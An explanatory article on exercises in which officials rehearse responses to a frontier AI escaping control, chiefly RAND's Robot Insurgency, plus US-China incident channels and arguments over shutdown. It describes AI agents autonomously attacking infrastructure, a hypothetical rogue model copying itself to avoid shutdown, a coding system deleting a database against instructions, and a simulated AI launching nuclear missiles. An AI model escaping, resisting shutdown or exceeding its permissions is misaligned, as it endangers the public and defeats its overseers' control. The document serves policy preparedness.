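# Exercises Rehearsing Government Decisions When a Frontier AI System Escapes Its Developer's Control

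## What these exercises rehearse and how they are run

Since about 2025, think tanks and forecasting groups have run exercises in which current and former government officials, usually alongside policy analysts, respond to a fictional crisis in which an advanced AI system is acting outside anyone's control. The players discuss what the government should do and agree on recommendations, and the organisers publish some of what they heard. The fullest account so far, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), comes from RAND, a US research organisation. It covers four groups that worked through the same scenario over two months beginning in spring 2025.

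The players in that story act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level US national security officials who prepare options for the President. A cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible, which could be China, terrorists, or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that no one commands. They have to make recommendations before they find out. The story then moves forward a week, and in another briefing an expert tells them that AI agents carried out the attacks autonomously. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and no one has identified a motive.

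### Degrees of lost control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has escaped when it runs or acts outside the computers and limits its developer set for it. Loss of control is a broader term for a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop it. Either can happen without the other. A developer could lose control of a model that never leaves its data centre, and someone could find and delete an escaped copy within an hour.

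Definitions of loss of control differ on how bad things must be before the term applies, and so do the two that went through the widest consultation. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models covers any case in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrates the difference with a real case in which a coding system wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the EU definition but not under the other, because people regained control easily. The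 difference would matter in a crisis room. Under the EU definition, loss of control has arguably happened already, and news of another case is no reason to wake the President, whereas under the second definition it is an emergency from the first minute.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose degrees of loss of control, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a case affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the system from doing further damage and to halt any harmful process it has already started. The mildest degree, a Deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. The wiped database would belong here. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction.

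The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control falls at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, though Stix and colleagues do not claim that this boundary is exact. They started with a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation.

The scale rests on rather little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their cost. The least costly of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, so none is a Deviation, and four end in extinction. Because the literature gives so little detail on persistence, they used the same cost estimate for it as for severity, so the two measures always move together on their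 chart. This is especially awkward for studying escapes, because a copy of a model that nobody can delete but that does little harm would be highly persistent and hardly severe, and the three degrees have no obvious place for it.

RAND's scenario goes well beyond a Deviation. It is either Bounded or Strict, depending on whether anyone can still stop the agents, which the players must judge in the second half of the session.

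### A discussion without an opponent

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which players in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis, without deploying real forces or systems. US emergency planners routinely use this format. The *Exercise Design Team Instructions* of America's PrepareAthon!, a US preparedness campaign, divide the design work into eleven steps and assume that planning starts at least three months before the exercise.

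People often call these sessions games, though some specialists would object. The economist Thomas Schelling held that a game needs at least two sides that make decisions separately, neither of which can see the other's plans or knows everything the other has decided. He argued that a single team working together cannot produce the bluffing, misreading and bargaining that arise between such sides. The gaming blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) quotes him and explains how competitive games work. In the two-team crisis games that William Jones wrote about at RAND in 1985, each team had to write a full set of instructions by the end of a move. A control team then decided what those instructions led to, chose how far to advance the clock, and wrote new scenario papers for the next move. Other designs use a model to calculate the results. In a RAND study of packaging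 waste, players from government and industry chose regulations and investments, and the model worked out prices, profits and losses before the next round.

Some games about AI also have players pursue rival aims. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about possible AI futures. It reports competitive patterns such as destabilising races and companies whose interests diverge from those of their governments.

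RAND's exercise has no such contest. All the players sit on the same committee, and nobody plays China or the AI. Nobody scores the recommendations. The organisers write the scenario beforehand, so the players' choices in the first stage don't change the scenario in the second. The format can show where officials agree, where they disagree, and what they ask for but cannot get.

Each session lasts two hours, takes ten to 16 players and requires no preparation, so that RAND can repeat it with many different audiences. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, convenes the committee and prompts discussion. The game has two turns, each of which starts with new information and ends with the players' decisions. In each turn, a subject expert briefs the group and takes questions, and the players then debate objectives and the courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared.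 Players represent the interests of the post they hold in the game, but they don't have to imitate any real holder of it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technical weaknesses otherwise the same as today's.

Notetakers record the needs that players state and those that the discussion implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes from every run to identify the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks they lacked. A playbook is a response plan, written before a crisis, that sets out who does what and in which order. The result is an after-action report, a written account of what players discussed and decided and what the organisers conclude from it. A need listed in the report may be one that a former deputy secretary demanded or one that an analyst inferred from confused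 debate, and the wording does not always make clear which.

### The "Day After" method

RAND developed the format long before escaped AI models were a concern. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used it for the US Air Force to explore nuclear proliferation after the Cold War. They ran four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the military, the press and research organisations. One series began with the loss of central control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The exercises were in part a survey of opinion, meant to learn which policies Washington was likely to consider in such a crisis.

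Two years later the same method went to work on cyberattack. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, in which Iran attacks American and Saudi computer systems during a confrontation in the Persian Gulf around the year 2000. It had three steps:

1. **"The Day of".** Players meet a change in the strategic situation, or the first signs of one, and decide how to respond.
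2. **"The Day After".** The same crisis has moved on, a major event has taken place, and the players deal with its aftermath.
3. **"The Day Before".** Players return to a time before the crisis and consider what the government could do in the near future to avert it.

*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* says the third step distinguishes this method from other crisis exercises. It compares the step to a "pre-mortem", in which people who have drafted a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. Players think harder about what would have prevented the disaster because they have just played through it.

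Molander and colleagues report broad agreement among the 1995 players that a dramatic measure such as shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some players doubted that anyone could do it in the middle of a crisis. The first recommendation from the series was that the federal government needed a single focal point for leadership, in the Executive Office of the President. Thirty years later, officials in the AI exercises are still asking what to shut down and who should give the order, though the adversary is now AI agents rather than Iran.

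RAND calls the present series "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term that often means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The two turns match the first two steps of the older method. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response given what they now know. The third step has become optional. In some sessions the players "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone should have done beforehand to prevent or soften it. At least two of the four Robot Insurgency runs included this.

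Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy will more likely change in response to particular incidents, so contingency planning is the useful thing to do now. Given that RAND holds the exercises for this reason, it is curious to leave out the step of asking experienced officials what they would have wanted in place a year earlier, which seems the most direct way to plan. RAND's answer, in effect, is that the first two turns already provide this information, because anything players look for and do not find is a candidate for building before the crisis.

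### The exercises on record

RAND has run far more sessions than it has written up. Rich Girven, describing the series for RAND around the time its first report came out in October 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player hours. The RAND page *"Day After" AGI Games* later gave a larger but less exact count of "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Among the published reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race for AGI between the United States and China, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological threat. Only the Robot Insurgency report concerns AI that has escaped control, so the detailed public evidence on how officials would handle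 an escape comes from four afternoons of discussion.

Despite the government setting, only 17 of the 50 players in those four runs were current or former government principals or staff, by RAND's count. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The best-known exercise run by a government agency rehearsed an attack on an AI system rather than an escape by one. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, held a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from the US government, foreign governments and the private sector took part, including people from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The Axios article *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving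 a critical AI system. Much of the benefit seems to have come from CISA and the companies learning whom to call at each other's organizations when an AI-related incident happens. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents.

| Exercise and organiser | Date | Players | Scenario | What is public | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, RAND | Two months from spring 2025 | 50 over four runs: 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts | A deadly cyberattack proves to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Full after-action report by Smith and colleagues, October 2025 | **Escaped model** |
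| Two Moonshots, RAND | Report of October 2025 | Six groups, each under a simulated National Security Advisor | China announces a $200 billion AGI programme; a US company says it already has AGI | After-action report by Predd and colleagues | Competition between states |
| Viral Uplift, RAND | Report of 2026 | Groups in the same Day After series | A biological threat in which AI plays a part | After-action report by Shenk and colleagues | Misuse |
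| CISA tabletop | June 2024 | More than 50 experts from governments and companies | A cyberattack involving a critical AI system | Press account by Axios; CISA kept the details private | Attack on an AI system |
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 games over four years | Role-players in facilitated games | A race to develop advanced AI | Paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024 | AI race |

Other exercises have dealt more closely with escape. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has held sessions, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has run a simulation. There have also been exercises in Europe. The accounts of these exercises are short.

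None of the exercises in the table is a government's own rehearsal for an escaped model, but this is weak evidence that no government has held one in private. CISA did not disclose the incident it simulated. Axios describes withholding this information as standard practice for tabletop exercises, and an agency that had rehearsed an escape would have at least as much reason to withhold it.

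## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, turn by turn

The four groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario differed greatly in their makeup. The figures below come from Smith and colleagues' published participant table, and the totals are sums of its entries.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
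| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |
| Government people in the total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |

Run 4 consisted entirely of government people, 11 of the 17 who took part in the series. Run 3 had only one, a staff member, alongside 11 analysts, nine of them junior. A point that came up in every run therefore probably doesn't depend much on who attended. When a point came up in only one or two runs, Smith and colleagues don't say which runs, so a reader can't tell whether former deputy secretaries or junior researchers raised it.

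The report's text also seems to conflict with its table. According to the text, two groups included senior principals playing posts they knew from experience, and two mixed former principals with analysts. This suggests that every run had at least one principal, but the table shows none in run 3.

RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. Most of those still in government were civil servants, and several were military officials. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from more than one administration. The Department of Homeland Security is not listed, a noticeable gap because the scenario involved water and power systems and the players ended up using that department's list of critical infrastructure sectors. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of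 action as it went along, so the four groups did not face exactly the same crisis.

### Turn 1: an attack without a known culprit

The first briefing is set in late 2025 or early 2026 and covers the attack in Los Angeles and elsewhere. Attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack) has so far failed. Broadly, the committee can either take military action to deter or defeat the states that appear to be involved, or shut down digital systems to contain any AI agents inside them and limit the economic damage. The second option puts an escaped model among the suspects from the start, so the exercise can show how officials weigh that possibility but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

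All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because their recommendations depended on the answer. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an escaped model was responsible, players thought the United States would have to cooperate with China very quickly, so that both could lock down their networks before the agents spread further.

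Players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. Smith and colleagues write that the United States would find it very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while trying to work closely with China against AI agents operating worldwide.

Under two of the three responses, the United States would seek China as a partner, so mistaking terrorists for an escaped model would probably do little harm. Mistakes about whether China is responsible would do more harm. If Washington mobilises against China and the culprit turns out to be an escaped model, it has antagonised the one government that can clear Chinese networks, and the agents go on spreading while the two militaries watch each other. If Washington shares what it knows with Beijing and Beijing was responsible, the attacker learns how far the American investigation has got and gains time to act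 elsewhere. Smith and colleagues do not report how likely the players thought each culprit was, or how sure they would have to be before acting against China. Both would be among the most useful things to know for planning, because a committee that demands near-certainty before it mobilises needs very different intelligence from one that would act on a strong suspicion.

The committee has good reason to wait for better evidence, but faces growing pressure to act without it. Several players across all four runs wanted the government to invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled cyberattacks faster. Players in every run also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming in the next few days, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. The exercise doesn't show how long a real committee would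 wait for attribution, because the story jumps ahead a week and provides it whatever the players have decided.

To attribute the attack, players also wanted to be able to trace the agents' origin or owner and find out whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. Origin does not establish intent, since a Chinese laboratory's model might attack American water plants without anyone in Beijing having wanted it to. Saying "China did it" would then be true of the model's origin but badly misleading as a reason to mobilise around Taiwan. An American company's model could do the same thing in China, and the committee would have to explain it. By the second turn players know that no one is commanding the agents, but Smith and colleagues do not report that anyone told the players who built them.

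The other questions in the first turn were about what to switch off. Players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down cyber-physical systems (machines and industrial equipment controlled by software) on a wide scale. They asked for ways to shut down only the riskiest ones. That would require things the government does not have: knowledge of which systems are in use across the country, working contacts with the companies that own them, and perhaps shutdown switches and manual backups inside the machines. Many of the robots may be imported, so the government would also need contacts with foreign manufacturers.

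Players also wanted a list of the infrastructure most at risk, with advice on how to take it offline before the attack reached it. They knew too little to write one themselves, so they used Homeland Security's list of sectors, which includes electricity but doesn't specify which plants to disconnect first. They were also unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy and daily life, and asked for estimates.

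### Steps that hold for any culprit

Because so much turned on a fact they did not have, players looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They called these "no-regret" options and named three:

- harden cyber defences around critical infrastructure and around military assets such as command, control and communications;
- isolate data centres that may be compromised;
- draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

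These three measures are probably the most practical result of the first turn, because a committee could begin all of them within the hour. They are "no-regret" in the sense that they make sense whoever is responsible, but they could still do harm. Hospitals, banks and government offices may all depend on a data centre that the committee wants to isolate, and isolating it would disrupt them needlessly if the centre turned out to be clean. The third measure is also only a plan, although machines have already killed people in the scenario.

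None of the three involves talking to another government, so they leave the hardest choice of the turn unresolved. A short message to Beijing might have belonged on the list. Whether the culprit was China, terrorists or an escaped model, Washington would want to know how the Chinese leadership was interpreting events, and asking would commit it to very little. The players' point about incompatible responses applies much less to a phone call than to large commitments such as moving a fleet or opening up networks for joint work.

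### Turn 2: agents that no one commands

After the second briefing established that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame, many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They therefore focused on what the government should build before such a crisis.

The finding that preparation matters most owes a lot to how RAND wrote the scenario. Whether the committee shuts down half the country in the first turn or does nothing, the agents reach the same position in the second. If the agents had held a few dozen data centres instead of a foothold everywhere, the players might have had more to say about how to fight them. The finding may well be right, but a scenario in which it is already too late could hardly have led to a different one.

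Players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure too thoroughly for operators to recover it easily. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care in case the originals were lost.

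In every run, the players recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the global telecommunications network needed for this coordination. Response plans would do well to start with how their users will reach each other.

The agents in the story never communicate with the committee, so players had to guess at their goals. The players wanted to better understand an AI agent's motives and psychology, partly to find a way to communicate with it. They also asked for rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when and how armed forces may use force, because in the story the United States had never faced an autonomous adversary that existed mainly in computer networks. It is hard to judge how much these requests would matter in practice.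 RAND supplied no motive, so the discussion could not show whether knowing one would have changed anyone's recommendation.

Players disagreed most openly about the public's role, which came up in two runs. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would hinder their response. In the second they asked what people might do to protect themselves. Some players argued that a threat on this scale called for something like civil defence, in which civilians might even destroy machines that could pose a danger. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse and wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a messaging plan either way.

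Some players in every run also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would take AI. They wanted a plan to keep research and development going during a cyberattack, so that the country could build and deploy defensive systems quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the wish to isolate data centres, since the defenders would need data centres too, and Smith and colleagues do not describe any group working out which ones to keep running. Many players noted that most people who understand these models work in the private sector, and some suggested quickly partnering with AI companies instead of building the expertise inside government. Either way, officials would still depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

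Finally, players wanted options for deterring China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with it. This request complicates the division between the three culprits, because even when everyone knows that AI agents are to blame, Washington would be asking Beijing for help while warning it not to take advantage.

### What every run had in common

Smith and colleagues sorted all this into seven key issues, seven missing capabilities and five playbooks. They state the number of runs in which some entries came up, but attribute others only to "participants".

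| | All four runs | One or two runs | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key issues** | Who did it, and whether China was involved; what similar attacks could follow; how to shut down specific systems | How the public would respond (two) | Which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug; the effects of emergency measures on the economy and society; what the AI agents want and how to communicate with them |
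| **Capabilities** | Targeted shutdown, in coordination with companies; counterattack on the agents; backups for critical infrastructure; a back channel to China | Secure communications (one) | Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks; deterrence of opportunistic states |
| **Playbooks** | Diplomatic channels for international cooperation; continuity of AI research during an attack | Public messaging (two) | Targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure; rules of engagement for novel threats |

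Smith and colleagues' three headline priorities are rapid analysis, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan, written in advance, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Players said the country had not yet done the thinking for such a plan. The report's entry for rapid analysis gives no count of the people who raised it, but that is not evidence that few did. Elsewhere, Smith and colleagues describe players in every run asking for faster attribution, which depends on rapid analysis.

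The left-hand column is mostly about stopping machines and communicating with foreign governments. Players wanted the government to be able to stop the machines but doubted that it could. In the two runs where they worked backwards from the crisis to how it might have been prevented, they also worried about the security and civil-rights implications of putting shutdown switches in so many networked products. For communication, they wanted something that two governments could set up with little new technology.

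RAND planned to run the scenario again with some of what players had lacked. In one version they could attribute the attack quickly, and in another they would get ready-made playbooks to criticise. The first version would directly test the main finding. If players who learn the culprit on the first day still disagree about what to do, attribution was a smaller part of the problem than earlier players believed.

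### The line to Beijing

Players in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital against an escaped model, and that the two countries should set up a back channel before they needed it. They would use it first to learn about the danger and later to coordinate a response. Eleven months after RAND published the report, the United States and China announced a similar arrangement.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news outlet udn (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 25 September, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel"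 for AI incidents and a further round of dialogue by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that there was no formal AI agreement. It argues that the two governments should be in the habit of talking before the first crisis, a view close to that of RAND's players.

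It is still unclear what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system knocked a hospital offline by accident.

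Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. If agents from one country broke into websites in the other in the same way, Triolo's would trigger an alert, but Chan's might not. RAND's scenario meets both thresholds in the first turn, but by then 26 people are dead and Beijing is already one of Washington's suspects. A low threshold would bring warnings early enough to help, but it would also produce many alerts about minor break-ins that neither government may want to admit to.

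Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The division is sensible, but the sender of an alert has to know which kind of incident it faces, and RAND's committee cannot tell at any point in the first turn. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes the same difficulty for the government receiving the alert. He writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial would not be enough, since an attacker would send one too. Each side would have to hand over evidence, such as network logs or a captured copy of the agents, and some of it would expose how its own defences work. Triolo therefore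 thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff.

By November the channel was still mostly a plan. In a speech on the 10th, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

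On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures, as described in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. This matters more than usual for the channel because the trade truce was due to expire in January, and the AI dialogue runs under the same arrangements as the trade talks, so a government that walks out over tariffs or chips could also end up abandoning discussions of AI incidents.

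Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The understanding covers armed forces' use of AI they control, so it would do little about a model that nobody controls. According to udn, the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated it as upcoming on 24 November. It is not publicly clear whether the meeting took place or what it decided, and there is no public evidence yet of a working channel.

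Even an imperfect line to Beijing would ease the dilemma RAND's players described. The American and Chinese militaries already keep contacts open while they prepare for a possible conflict. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. With a similar arrangement for AI, a president could raise readiness around Taiwan and still ask Beijing what it was seeing on its own networks. Mobilisation would still be incompatible with the deep collaboration that players wanted against an escaped model, but Washington would have a way to find out whether it needed to mobilise or collaborate.

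### An incident the US team kept to itself

RAND's format could not test whether officials would pick up the phone, because nobody played China. In contrast, Red Horizon, a Harvard crisis exercise for senior leaders from government, the military and industry, divides up to 70 participants into American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams, each with confidential objectives. Dozens of specialists run the communication and combat systems.

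*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, says that a software crash in the 2018 exercise caused an AI program to take over the American side. The program's goal was to win, and it tried to do so by launching the entire US nuclear arsenal at Russia and China. The American players saw missile paths cover their screen and a clock counting down from fifty seconds. They wondered whether the Russians and Chinese could see it too, and how to signal that it was an error. A specialist at the computer then cancelled the launches one by one. Will Weinfield, a participant, recalled that the specialist finished with about five seconds left. The other teams noticed nothing, and the Americans did not tell them until the final debrief.

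This story is fairly weak evidence because it rests largely on one participant's memory, recounted in an essay that ends by inviting readers to sign up for the 2021 exercise. The crash also seems to have been an unscripted fault, so the players may have kept quiet partly because they were unsure whether it was part of the exercise.

Still, the Red Horizon team's silence is easy to understand, although it fits poorly with what RAND's players said they would do. In RAND's second turn, the agents have already attacked the whole world, so the players have nothing left to hide and cooperation is their only option. No one else had seen the Red Horizon team's failure, and reporting it would have meant telling two nuclear-armed rivals that the team had briefly lost command of its missiles.

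An escape from an American laboratory could easily begin in the same way. Washington would hear of it first, little damage would be visible abroad, and both the company and the government would have reasons to hope they could clean up before Beijing noticed. But a warning would be most useful at that stage, while there were still few copies to find. Triolo's first condition for the incident channel, that each government require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, would ensure that Washington knew about the escape but leave it free to keep the escape secret.

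## Three views on shutting the system down

People who have played through or studied crises involving an escaped AI model disagree about how much to switch off, how soon, and whether any AI should stay on. Some favour an early broad shutdown, in which governments switch off whole classes of computers, networks or data centres at once, whether or not the model has reached them. Others prefer a targeted shutdown, in which officials and the companies that own the systems switch off only those that look infected or most exposed. A third group would keep trusted AI systems running throughout, because people working without AI may be too slow to find or fight an escaped model.

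Few people hold only one of these views. RAND's players asked for both targeted shutdown and AI-enabled defence in the same sessions. But the views lead to different orders in the first hours of a crisis.

### The case for an early broad shutdown

People who favour shutting down early and widely argue that software acts faster than committees can decide. As Vox explains, today's models already run across several data centres, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to every server it could access before people worked out how to stop it. Stopping it might then require switching off all or much of the internet.

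*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario of how AI could develop. Early in the scenario, a fictional company's safety team finds that one of its models, if it escaped, might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team can't tell whether the model would try to do any of this, or how well it would cope over the following weeks.

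A short delay could matter so much because the number of copies could grow exponentially. Suppose ten copies exist when officials first meet, and the number doubles every day. There would be 1,280 copies after one week and more than 160,000 after two. No one knows the true rate, and growth would slow once the copies ran short of suitable computers. But if anything like this happened, the second week of discussion would be far more harmful than the first.

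Supporters of this view can also argue that an outage is usually easier to reverse than an escape. Engineers know how to restart a data centre, but nobody may ever be able to recall a model once unknown people hold copies in unknown places. This is probably their best argument, though an outage can also cause irreversible harm if patients die because hospital systems have stopped working.

Officials who act early also face a less capable system. The forum essay *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that escapes its developer to avoid building a successor that might not share its goals. That model is only about as capable as a person, so an off switch could still be useful against it. The switch might fail against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If so, officials who wait for proof may miss the only period when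 a shutdown could work.

Governments may well wait before ordering a shutdown. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes players who had no clear trigger for treating an AI incident as a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Those exercises concerned misuse, but the problem would be worse with an escape, because the first signs may look like an ordinary break-in or a software fault. An early broad shutdown therefore needs a trigger that governments have agreed on beforehand. It would also have to be sensitive, so it would sometimes go off when nothing had escaped.

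### The case for a targeted shutdown

Supporters of a targeted shutdown worry most about those false alarms and about the harm a broad shutdown would do even if the alarm were real. Hospitals, water companies and payment systems use many of the same networks and data centres that an escaped model would use, so switching everything off would cause some of the damage an attacker would aim to cause. Smith and colleagues report that RAND's players wanted plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure partly to avoid catastrophic effects on US residents.

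Companies have a role in this view because network owners know which machines are on their networks, which services depend on those machines and in what order to restart them. An official cannot get this information from a list of infrastructure sectors. Responders also need working networks to reach each other, so a broad shutdown could cut off the people carrying it out.

A targeted shutdown may also preserve evidence. RAND's players saw value in capturing versions of the model for study. Investigators are more likely to capture one if they isolate and examine an infected machine than if someone cuts power to the whole building.

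A targeted shutdown might even be faster than a broad one, contrary to the usual view. A president will want to be very sure before switching off much of the economy, but could approve isolating three data centres on a strong suspicion. If the model is still in those data centres, isolating them on the first day does more good than a broad shutdown in the second week.

All of this depends on knowing where the model is. A response that clears 99 machines but misses one may achieve very little, because the remaining copy can spread again. In the European exercises, RAND found that national agencies could not work out what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were. Governments that worked with the developer and relied on its account of the model could not confidently judge the risk.

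Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency raised some of these problems themselves, asking how a targeted shutdown would work if the agents had already compromised the machines that were supposed to respond to it. Some suggested that the switches would have to be physical parts of the equipment. A targeted shutdown of the agents in the scenario's second turn would have become a broad shutdown carried out in stages.

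### The case for keeping trusted AI running

The third view starts from a concern that the other two rely on people to do the searching. If an escaped model can work day and night at many times human speed, it may leave each hiding place before a human team finds it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general argument, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose developers have solved alignment, so that some AI systems reliably pursue what people want. These systems could do on people's behalf whatever an escaped model might do to gain money, computers or influence. Neither side would then have better methods, so the result would depend mostly on which side has more resources. At the start of an escape, people and their AI systems hold nearly all the resources.

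A broad shutdown gives up that lead. While the world's data centres are running, a model hidden on a few computers has a negligible share of compute (the chips and data centres on which AI models run). Once governments shut down the rest, those few computers may hold the most capable AI still running.

Defensive AI systems can help against an escaped model by watching networks for signs of intrusion and repairing weaknesses. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a more aggressive approach, in which a government sends out specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system directly. This would be more targeted than a global internet shutdown, which would severely disrupt essential services. But it is speculative, and the tools could themselves escape control.

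A gentler option is to make infrastructure hard enough to attack that an escaped model can do little damage. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that gives an optimistic assessment of designing safeguards for critical infrastructure against a superintelligence. The post argues that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against terrorists, hostile states and companies that used a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. But hardening has to be done before a model escapes, so it doesn't help officials who have just learned that one has.

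Opponents of this third view ask how much freedom the defending systems would need. If the systems may only follow simple, predictable instructions, they could be too slow against a model with no such limits. If officials let them run the whole campaign, they may be fast enough, but people will have given up control to one set of AI systems to keep it from another. It is also unclear when the emergency would end, because as long as a hidden copy might exist, someone can keep arguing for a stronger defender.

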